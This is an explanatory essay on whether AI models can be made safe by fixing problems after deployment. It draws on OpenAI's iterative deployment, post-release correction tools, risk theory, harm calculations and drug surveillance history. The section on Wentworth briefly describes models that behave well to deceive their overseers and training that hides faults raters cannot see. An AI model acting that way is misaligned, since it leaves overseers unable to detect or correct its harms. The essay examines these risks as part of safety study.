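# Whether Fix-After-Incident Safety Works for Widely Deployed AI Models

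## What fix-after-incident safety assumes

Fix-after-incident safety means relying on correcting a system after it has caused harm, instead of preventing the harm before release. An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or nearly does. Carmakers, drug companies and software firms have worked partly this way for decades, and so do the companies that build large AI models. They test a model, release it, watch how people use it and repair what goes wrong. No large developer relies on repair alone, but they all rely on it for the problems their tests miss. Tests miss many problems when hundreds of millions of people use a product for purposes nobody listed in advance.

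### The case for releasing and repairing

The argument for fixing problems after incidents starts from the limits of testing before release. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a new system. Later research supports this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Other researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams,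 2023) points out that outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by connecting it to other software, so the model in use may be able to do more than the model that was tested.

OpenAI's answer is a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system to a widening circle of people, studies how they use it, and improves the safeguards as it goes. Its longest defence of the policy is *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement that Fortune (2025) covered in March 2025. The defence rests on the view that AI progresses in a series of steps, so the current system is the best evidence about the next one and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2, its thinking was more along the lines of AI leaping at some moment from toy problems to changing the world. On that view,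 the only way to prepare is to treat today's systems with more caution than their power warrants.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of this policy at OpenAI. While using a new model built to work on its own for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Over the next several weeks, OpenAI saw no serious breach of the safeguards. This is evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. But the policy was about as easy to apply here as it could be, because the model had few users, they worked for the company, and OpenAI could withdraw the model at once.

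In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) extends the argument from models to the rules that govern them. He argues that solid estimates of how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon may be out of reach until systems that clearly pose the risk exist. Other industries took decades to mature, so he wants companies to publish rough safety commitments now and revise them often. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.) His argument supports learning by doing, but it gives less support to releasing a dangerous model in order to learn from it, because, as he says, the risks may be significant by the time the evidence exists.

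Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the 2025 statement. According to Fortune, he thinks it biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for present models but doubts that progress will stay smooth. Safety measures that worked for one model may fail for the next, and may well do so just when failures become more dangerous. He would keep the policy only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". The disagreement is mainly about whether the next failure will be about as large as the last one.

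OpenAI tries to prevent the gravest harms rather than repair them later. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The defensible form of fix-after-incident safety is therefore a narrower one, in which developers prevent severe harms and find and fix the rest in use. Its weakness is that someone has to sort the severe harms from the rest before release, using the same tests whose limits are the reason for fixing problems after release.

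### Models, weights and releases

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from learning on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its weights are the billions or even trillions of learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, to fit it to a purpose or teach it to refuse certain requests.

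The public usually uses AI models as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Another part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Fine-tuning the model takes longer and can also change behaviour that the provider meant to keep.

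A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls. People use it through an app or through an interface (an API) that lets other companies' software send it requests. The provider can change the model for everyone, including by returning users to an earlier version (a rollback), as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Many people make derivatives, which are models produced by further training another model or altering its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that a host can push a fix to all its users, while the developer of an open-weight model has no guarantee that anyone will adopt one.

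### Six steps from harm to repair

For a repair to protect people, six things have to happen in order.

1. Harm occurs. Repair can work only if the early cases are limited enough that stopping the later ones is still worth something. After a large enough catastrophe the other five steps have little left to do.
2. Someone notices. The measure here is the detection delay, the time from the first harm to its recognition by someone able to act on it. A user who comes to harm and tells nobody does not end the delay, and neither does a complaint that sits unread.
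3. Someone traces the cause to the model. How much tracing is enough depends on the remedy. For a rollback it suffices to know that the new version is to blame, whereas a targeted repair needs some idea of why.
4. Someone makes a remedy, that is, a change meant to stop the harm, such as a patch, a retrained model, a rollback or a withdrawal. The measure is remedy effectiveness: the share of the harm that the remedy prevents in the copies that have it.
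5. The remedy reaches the copies in use. The measure is the completion rate, the share of affected products or copies that have received the remedy.
6. Someone checks that the harm has stopped, by measuring the harm and not by counting announcements.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each week, in a product with 500 million weekly users. It harms 5,000 people a week, or 50,000 if a remedy takes ten weeks to prepare. Suppose the remedy then reaches 80% of the copies and prevents 80% of the harm in each. If the harm falls evenly across copies, the remedy prevents 64% of it, which is the completion rate times the remedy effectiveness (0.8 × 0.8). The fault still harms 1,800 people a week, and if everyone skips the sixth step, nobody knows about them. A complete failure at any step is worse. For example, even a fully effective remedy prevents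 no harm if nobody installs it.

Developers' own procedures follow much of this chain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press as ways the company may learn of an incident. Response teams then look for the root cause, contain the problem and work on a longer-term solution. The last step is a retrospective, "if needed", to record lessons. The published outline includes no measure of whether the harm has stopped.

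The tracing step is harder for AI than the list makes it look. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot explain how a particular input led to a particular output, because what a model has learned is spread across so many weights. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed the application, and the user.

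There is almost no public evidence about the sixth step. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses in 6,893 of 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, using one media article per entry. Its categories range from technical corrections and restrictions to lawsuits, compensation and denial. But the articles record what organisations announced. The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the announced actions or whether those actions reduced the harm, and they leave that question to future work.

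### What a provider can do after release

A provider has many options between leaving a faulty model running and switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call the available measures, including shutdown, deployment corrections and sort them into five groups. A provider can restrict users, by blocking particular people or by keeping the service open only to a vetted list. It can cap the amount of use, for instance the number of prompts per hour. It can limit features, by shortening the text the model can handle at once, filtering its outputs for malware or viral genomes, stopping customers from fine-tuning it, or trying to train a dangerous ability out of it. It can restrict what the model is used for, by forbidding high-stakes applications, cutting off its access to other software, or replacing the general model with a narrower one. Finally, it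 can shut the model down, which ranges from withdrawing the current version (and earlier ones, if reverting to them might not help) to destroying the model. Providers can combine these measures and set some of them to trigger automatically.

Most of the measures limit a fault's effects without changing the model's weights. This makes them fast and lets a provider act before anyone understands the cause, but the fault remains in the model and resurfaces if a filter fails. Retraining may also do less than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people's ratings guide further training, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not in itself remove the ability to produce them.

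They illustrate the tools with an imaginary case. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, users discover that they can now run AI agents for long stretches, and someone turns such agents against the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except listed safety-critical customers, then needs several months to identify the culprits and add further restrictions. Although the scenario is designed to show the process going well, the company learns of the campaign only from investigative journalists.

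Shutting down a model gets harder the longer it has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough to be built into other people's products. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to shut down a model once many businesses depend on it, since doing so would break customers' applications, drive customers to competitors and, in some industries, perhaps cause deaths. A long delay in detecting a problem therefore lets harm accumulate and also lets businesses grow more dependent on the model, which makes shutdown, the strongest remedy, harder to use.

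There is little dispute about the tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists content filters, user verification, tiered access and staged deployment among its recommended methods. Readiness to use them is less certain. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* describes current incident response for AI as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks tested in exercises.

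All of this applies only to hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there, and their first recommendation to developers is to keep control over access to their models.

### Why look at cars, drugs and software

AI's own record is too short and patchy to settle whether the six steps hold. Older industries have measured things that AI developers have not, including how long drugs stayed on sale before anyone recognised their side effects, how many recalled cars are ever repaired, and how many computers still run flawed software months after the patch came out. Some of these figures come from post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm after a product has gone on sale. The figures are relevant to AI because much of the chain consists of people whose habits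 do not depend much on the product, such as patients who never report a symptom, firms with reasons to wait, and owners who ignore a recall letter.

The comparison with cars can still mislead. The record of car recalls understates how reliably fixes reach hosted models, because users don't have to bring anything in for repair. It probably overstates how reliably fixes reach open-weight models, because carmakers can look up who owns their cars, while developers generally can't look up who has copies of an open-weight model.

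An engineer can usually find the failed part or faulty line of code, replace it, and test the replacement against a specification. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a behaviour that a model has learned. Bengio and colleagues note that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

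Drugs must pass a compulsory review before they are sold, while most risk management before an AI model's release is still voluntary. Karnofsky notes that drug approval in the United States generally requires studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen beforehand, and that risk assessment for nuclear plants concentrates on damage to the reactor core. Surveillance after a drug's approval therefore deals with the risks that remain after those studies, and the people doing it have some idea of what to look for. The possible harms of a general-purpose model are more varied, ranging from fraud to bad medical advice to help with cyberattacks.

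Software is the closest comparison to AI models, because attackers also look for ways around each fix. But even a widespread software flaw is usually in a particular product or component that its users can name. A few AI models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one of them can look like a separate local problem in each field.

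## Theory: when learning from harm costs less than preventing it

The best-known case for learning from harm rather than preventing it comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes life safer. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with harms as they occur and learning from them. He complained that public policy had drifted towards "trial without error", in which nobody may try something until someone has shown that it will do no harm.

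### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky also argues that precaution has victims, including the people a delayed or abandoned product would have helped and those whom expensive rules make poorer. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites Peter Huber's calculation that a 15% rise in income does about as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from the workplace. In *Risks in the Modern World*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sums up Wildavsky's test by saying that safety rules "must save more people than they kill". The victims of precaution are hard to count because nobody files an incident report when, for example, a chatbot refuses to tell a worried parent which symptoms need a doctor.

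Preventing a harm also requires people to know what it will be, how likely it is and what would stop it, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky think is often impossible. Resilience requires less prediction but more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good organisation, which people can use on problems that nobody foresaw.

Wildavsky did prefer anticipation in some cases, but only where people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of his 1988 book. If they have just one of the two, he thought prevention could easily do more harm than good. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described a different exception. If the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". The worst risks from AI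 are hard to predict and hard to recover from, so the 1988 test supports resilience while the 1978 test supports anticipation.

Wildavsky's theory also depends on errors being small and separate. He held that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as firms do in a market, so that the survivors can learn from the failures. This works when there are many different parts. A single model that answers 100 million requests a day is more like one large part, because a fault in it is present everywhere the model is used. Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses" fits a staged release better than a launch to everyone.

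Short accepts that people must take some risks to become safer, but he thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, whatever brings those hazards must do more good than harm. Short answers that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that part of the improvement comes from public health monitoring that Wildavsky's politics would hardly have allowed. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about who receives them. The people harmed by an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial. Finally, Wildavsky assumed that a company's short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, and Short says this assumption "has not often stood up to empirical inquiry".

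### Liability after harm or rules before it

The law can give companies a motive to learn. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of doing so: liability, where whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, and regulation, where an authority requires precautions in advance. Liability differs from simply waiting for harm because a firm that expects to pay has a reason to be careful before release, though the firm still decides how careful to be.

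According to Shavell, an economist, the better choice depends on four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** Liability does better when firms know more about the risk than the authority does.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability does worse when the harm could exceed what the firm owns.
- **Chance of a suit.** Liability does worse when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they can't trace the harm to its source.
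- **Administrative cost.** This often favours liability, because courts have work to do only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

He concluded that liability suits most everyday accidents, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Some features of AI development favour each approach. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But several companies usually share responsibility for an AI product, so a victim may not know whom to sue, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt any of them.

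A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), states the argument mathematically. A firm spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off if the firm chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)h. But the firm has assets of only y and is sued with probability q, so it minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y). Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, the firm is worth $2 billion, and victims sue one time in ten. The firm will then take as much care as if the accident would do $200 million of harm, a fiftieth of the actual amount.

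Shavell proves that regulation alone is best if the chance of a suit or the firm's assets are low enough. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay in full. Between these extremes, using both is best. The required standard can then usually be lower than under regulation alone, because the fear of suits leads the firms with the most dangerous activities to take more care than the standard requires.

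Nobody sues over an unrecognised harm. If people trace only 1% of the harms to the product, the firm bears at most 1% of their cost. A court could in principle make up for this by awarding a hundred times the damage, but then the firm would run out of money much sooner.

### Control becomes harder as a technology spreads

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, had as low an opinion of foresight as Wildavsky did, but he was less hopeful about correction. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't yet know its harms. Once they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. Changing its design and use would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen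 the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol (retold in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

A technology becomes harder to correct partly because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the politics of interest groups that form around the technology and resist control. Collingridge therefore recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it does is small and soon undone. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

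This argument is a reason for caution about relying on repair, but it offers little support for relying on prediction instead. It holds only if dependence on a technology grows faster than the means of correcting it. The provider of a hosted model keeps the technical means to correct it, though businesses that depend on the model may resist changes. The developer of an open-weight model loses those means at release.

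Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and Croy objects that if foresight is as bad as Collingridge says, a developer can't know whether future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. He thinks people can usually predict to some degree, and that how well they can predict should guide how much the developer spends. He would ask only that some of the options under development be easy to correct. This seems right, and it means that a policy of fixing problems later still needs a rough forecast of how bad they might get.

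### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines irreversible decisions, using the development of wild land as its case. If the consequences of development are uncertain and people will know more about them later, leaving the land alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even when the people deciding are not averse to risk.

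Suppose, as an invented example, that releasing a model's weights brings a benefit of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 300 if it isn't, and that the chance of its being safe is 80%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit to 90 but reveals whether the model is safe. The developer would then release only a safe model, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 90 = 72, so waiting is much better than releasing now. But if the developer could withdraw an unsafe model after losing only 30, immediate release would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting.

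The result also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment conflicts with that assumption for AI, since it holds that developers learn much of what they need to know from use. If the danger could be discovered only through release, the developer in the example would learn nothing by waiting a year. Release after the wait would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, less than the 20 from releasing at once.

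A developer usually has options between publishing a model's weights immediately and withholding them. It can test the model, give it to a few hundred vetted users, or host it for a year, and learn from each before taking the irreversible step of publishing the weights. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore strong against publishing a dangerous model's weights straight away, but weak against a hosted release that the provider can undo.

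### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Short uses Perrow's argument against Wildavsky's faith in backups. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous outputs will together miss one in 10,000 if they fail independently. If they miss the same outputs, as two filters built on the same model might, they will together miss one in 100.

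Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, infer from this that severe AI incidents are inevitable over time, and that reporting and other measures after release therefore matter more. Lodge (2009) likewise treats normal accidents as something organisations have to cope with. But the fact that prevention will sometimes fail doesn't mean repair will succeed. Repair needs time between the first failure and the worst of the damage, and tight coupling takes that time away.

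Perrow's argument applies to some uses of AI more than others. A chatbot's bad answer to one user doesn't cause the next user's bad answer, so the coupling is loose even if the same fault causes both. A chain of AI agents that act on one another's outputs without a person in between is much closer to the tightly coupled systems Perrow described.

### Problems that nobody sees

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses this approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. He thinks that if it works, humanity will probably survive without special effort, so people who worry about extinction should concentrate on the cases in which it fails. A later reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, lists five reasons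 he gives for failure. AI might suddenly become much more capable, so that the first attempt has to work. A model might behave well to deceive its overseers. Training might hide problems instead of removing them. People might not know what to look for. And some goals, such as helping a person understand something, are hard to measure without also rewarding mere persuasion.

Wentworth illustrates how problems get hidden with a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same defect, because it rewards outputs that look good to raters and so removes the faults they can see while favouring those they can't. His example of a slow harm is leaded petrol, whose damage would have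 shown up only in a test that ran for decades on a large population.

One commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, when it can work to different degrees, and that training on human feedback may fix enough problems to matter even if it hides others. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers file bugs, so extra research on such methods would rarely change the outcome. Another commenter wrote that the main problem is irreversible catastrophe, which limits the number of attempts whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. A third pointed out that competition and law already remove badly run organisations before they do too much damage. Someone replied that a company consists of people with different aims, and that a single AI system may lack this protection.

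The disagreement weakens the case for fix-after-incident safety less than it first appears, because Wentworth assumes that companies fix the problems customers notice as part of ordinary business. His argument concerns the problems customers don't notice, and it depends on the harms that matter most being among them. That is plausible for his main concern, future systems powerful enough to threaten human survival. For present chatbots, how much of the harm goes unnoticed is an empirical question.

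*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues, in response to Wentworth, that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people check them against experience, so it is better to make iteration possible where it now fails. Wentworth partly agrees, since he values research into the inner workings of models because it makes hidden problems visible. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asks whether very careful people could improve a tightly controlled AI step by step until it fully accepts correction, and roughly estimates the chance of success at 11%. A reply to the post says that fields with problems of this kind do make progress where the market punishes failure, but only if a fair share of buyers can recognise a bad product.

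### How many harms come before a repair

A simple model shows how much the number of harms before a developer acts depends on people recognising them. Suppose people use a product N times a day and each use causes harm with probability p. People recognise and report a share q of the harms, and the developer acts after k reports. Each report takes 1/q harms on average, so the expected number of harms before the developer acts is k/q. This number doesn't depend on N or p, because raising either one speeds up harms and reports in the same proportion.

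Making the remedy takes R days, during which NpR more harms occur. After that, Np(1 − ec) harms still occur each day, where c is the completion rate and e is the remedy's effectiveness.

This example uses N = 100 million, p = 1 in 10 million, q = 1%, k = 5, R = 10 days and e = 0.9. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI model. With them, the product causes 10 harms a day. The developer acts after an expected 500 harms, which takes about 50 days, and another 100 occur while it makes the remedy. The remedy cuts harms to one a day if it reaches every copy, but only to 9.1 a day if it reaches a tenth of them. The table changes one input at a time.

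| Case | Harms before action | Days before action | Harms while making the remedy | Harms per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, c = 1 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Remedy reaches a tenth of copies, c = 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Ten times the use, N = 1 billion | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A hundredth of the use, N = 1 million | 500 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Better recognition, q = 10% | 50 | 5 | 100 | 1 |

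Slow recognition causes nearly all the harm before the repair when a product is little used, but when it is very widely used, most of that harm occurs while the remedy is being made. A provider with a billion daily uses therefore gains a great deal from being able to roll back in an hour. Better recognition helps at any size, and it can be improved, since Wei and Heim found that some model developers give users no channel for reporting harm. If the completion rate is low, the harm after the remedy soon exceeds the harm before it. At 9.1 harms a day, it passes the first 600 harms within 66 days. Car recalls provide measured values of the completion rate, c.

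Prevention would require testing before release. By the statistical rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million harmless trials to be fairly confident that the rate of harm was below one in 10 million. Users get through that many in about seven hours. Suppose the tests would take 30 days and the product prevents 20 harms a day elsewhere, for example by giving good medical advice. The delay would then leave 600 harms unprevented, as many as the fault causes before its repair. If the tests take longer or the product does more good, release and repair results in less harm than prevention, as Wildavsky would expect. But prevention soon becomes the less harmful course if the repair reaches few copies.

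### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes that harm appears on the day of use. If it appears a year later, the product will have caused 3,650 harms before the first one appears. The total before the repair rises from 600 to 4,250, and repairing the model cannot help the people already harmed. The harm will probably also be harder to recognize, because fewer victims will connect it with the product after a year.

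The model counts every harm as equal. Suppose instead that one harm in 100,000 is a catastrophe 10 million times as bad as the others. The chance of a catastrophe among the first 600 harms is only 0.6%, but its expected damage equals that of 60,000 ordinary harms, a hundred times the damage from all the others together. In 99.4% of cases, the developer would see an ordinary, successful repair and learn nothing about the catastrophe. Wildavsky's exception for unrecoverable harm and Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting apply most strongly here.

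In the model, p, q and e are fixed. But an attacker who learns of a fault will use it deliberately, which raises p, and will choose victims or methods that attract few reports, which lowers q. The attacker will also look for ways around the remedy. If the remedy's effectiveness starts at 0.9 and halves every 30 days, 8.9 harms a day will remain after 90 days, even though every copy has the fix. Each new workaround may also lead to another k/q harms before the developer notices it.

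Wentworth's hidden problems make the calculation wrong even when there is no attacker. Suppose a model causes 10 harms a day, and people recognise only 1% of them, which are of a different kind from the rest. If the developer trains the model until that kind disappears, reports fall to zero, but the number of harms falls only to 9.9 a day.

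## Drug and device surveillance: how long harm goes unseen

Nobody has measured what share of the harm from AI models is recognised and reported, but researchers have measured this many times for medicines. Harm from medicines should be easier to notice and report, because drugs must go through trials first and doctors see many of the people who are harmed.

### From a suspicion to a withdrawal

Post-market surveillance usually starts with a suspicion, such as a doctor wondering whether a new drug is causing a patient's liver to fail. In the United States, patients and health professionals can report suspected reactions directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they don't have to. According to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, manufacturers also submit reports, which are classed as expedited if they describe serious reactions missing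 from the drug's label.

One report is weak evidence that a drug caused harm, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Analysts compare the number of reports with the number they would expect. A database of reports doesn't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so analysts estimate the expected number from the other reports. If 2% of all reports mention a heart attack, for example, then 1,000 reports about one drug should include about 20 heart attacks, and 60 would be three times the expected number. Analysts commonly call the result a signal if the low end of its margin of error is at least twice the expected number.

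In the third method, researchers search health records or insurance claims and compare how often patients fall ill while taking a drug and while not taking it. This doesn't require anyone to suspect the drug. The FDA set up a system for this, called Sentinel, in 2008, and by 2016 it held data on 178 million people (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*).

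If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator can publish a safety communication, add a warning to the label or require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. In the worst cases the drug leaves the market.

### Four years to the first official action

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events (3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications), which affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the affected drugs had theirs between 2.5 and 6.0 years.

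The trials before approval were too small and short to find many of these problems. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports earlier work by the same Yale group, which found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients with no cases of a harm can rule out only rates above about 1 in 330. A six-month trial also cannot detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

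The 4.2 years run from approval to official action, so they include the time before the drug first hurt anyone and the time the FDA spent deciding what to do after it knew. They leave out any harm that nobody has recognised yet. The figure therefore gives a rough idea of how long patients took a drug without an adequate warning, but not of how long the harm went unseen.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* covers some of the gravest reactions that came to light between 1997 and 2019. Researchers first described them in print a median of 7.5 years after the drug's approval. In ten cases the new warning came in the same year as that first publication or the year after, so for these drugs most of the delay came before anyone published the problem. For antibody drugs, according to *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings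 in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, most new boxed warnings followed an ordinary FDA warning, by a median of 3.6 years. In those cases the FDA already knew something about the risk, and the delay was in finding out how serious it was or in acting on it.

Newer studies don't show that the process has become much faster. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases approved between 1999 and 2018, found an average of 4.0 years to the first serious safety event. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found a median of only 2.2 years for 52 cancer drugs, 36 of which had a safety action. But most of those actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Of the 13 drugs whose compulsory follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had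 a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The simplest explanation is that people find more harm when they look for it, though the FDA may have asked for such analyses where it already expected trouble.

Whether a third is too many is debatable. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KFF Health News that the right number of problems to discover after launch is "the million-dollar question". The safety events range from fairly minor to fatal, but in the meantime the drug benefits people who have no other good treatment. Longer trials would find more of the problems but make those people wait longer for the drug.

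### Rofecoxib and the heart attacks that looked normal

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a common harm that surveillance missed. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and it was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers.

In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial called VIGOR, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The second explanation was more widely accepted at first. The label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial testing whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps found a higher risk of heart attack and stroke in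 patients taking the drug. Merck withdrew it that month.

By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, put the possible toll at 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That estimate may well be too high, because it multiplies the excess rate in the polyp trial by the number of users, many of whom probably took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients. For the United States alone, a more careful calculation gives 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease, many of them fatal.

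Doctors missed the harm from rofecoxib because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied 3,218 British patients, with an average age of 74, who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after being prescribed the drug. In one of the two analyses, current use raised the risk by 18%. If that is right, only about 15 of every 100 such events among current users were due to the drug (0.18 ÷ 1.18). A doctor who blamed age or smoking for any one of these events would probably have been right, so doctors judging each case separately would never have found the problem.

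The number of voluntary reports linking rofecoxib to heart attacks followed publicity, and perhaps lawsuits, much more closely than it followed the heart attacks themselves. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international collection, and found no report linking the drug to an acute heart attack until the last quarter of 2003. The reports did not amount to a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Reports then rose sharply. Of the 2,422 in the database by 2010, 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. The search covered only three narrow diagnostic terms, so it may have missed earlier reports that used plainer ones.

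Health records might have given a warning years earlier. In records covering 30 million Europeans, Patadia and colleagues found that patients had heart attacks 4.5 times as often while taking rofecoxib as while not taking it, and the increase was already visible in the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues could detect the danger in British records two years after launch by comparing the three months before each patient's heart attack with that patient's earlier months. Comparing patients with one another revealed it three years after launch. *The Tell-Tale Heart* used simpler data, the number of heart attack patients at two Boston hospitals. Admissions were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal.

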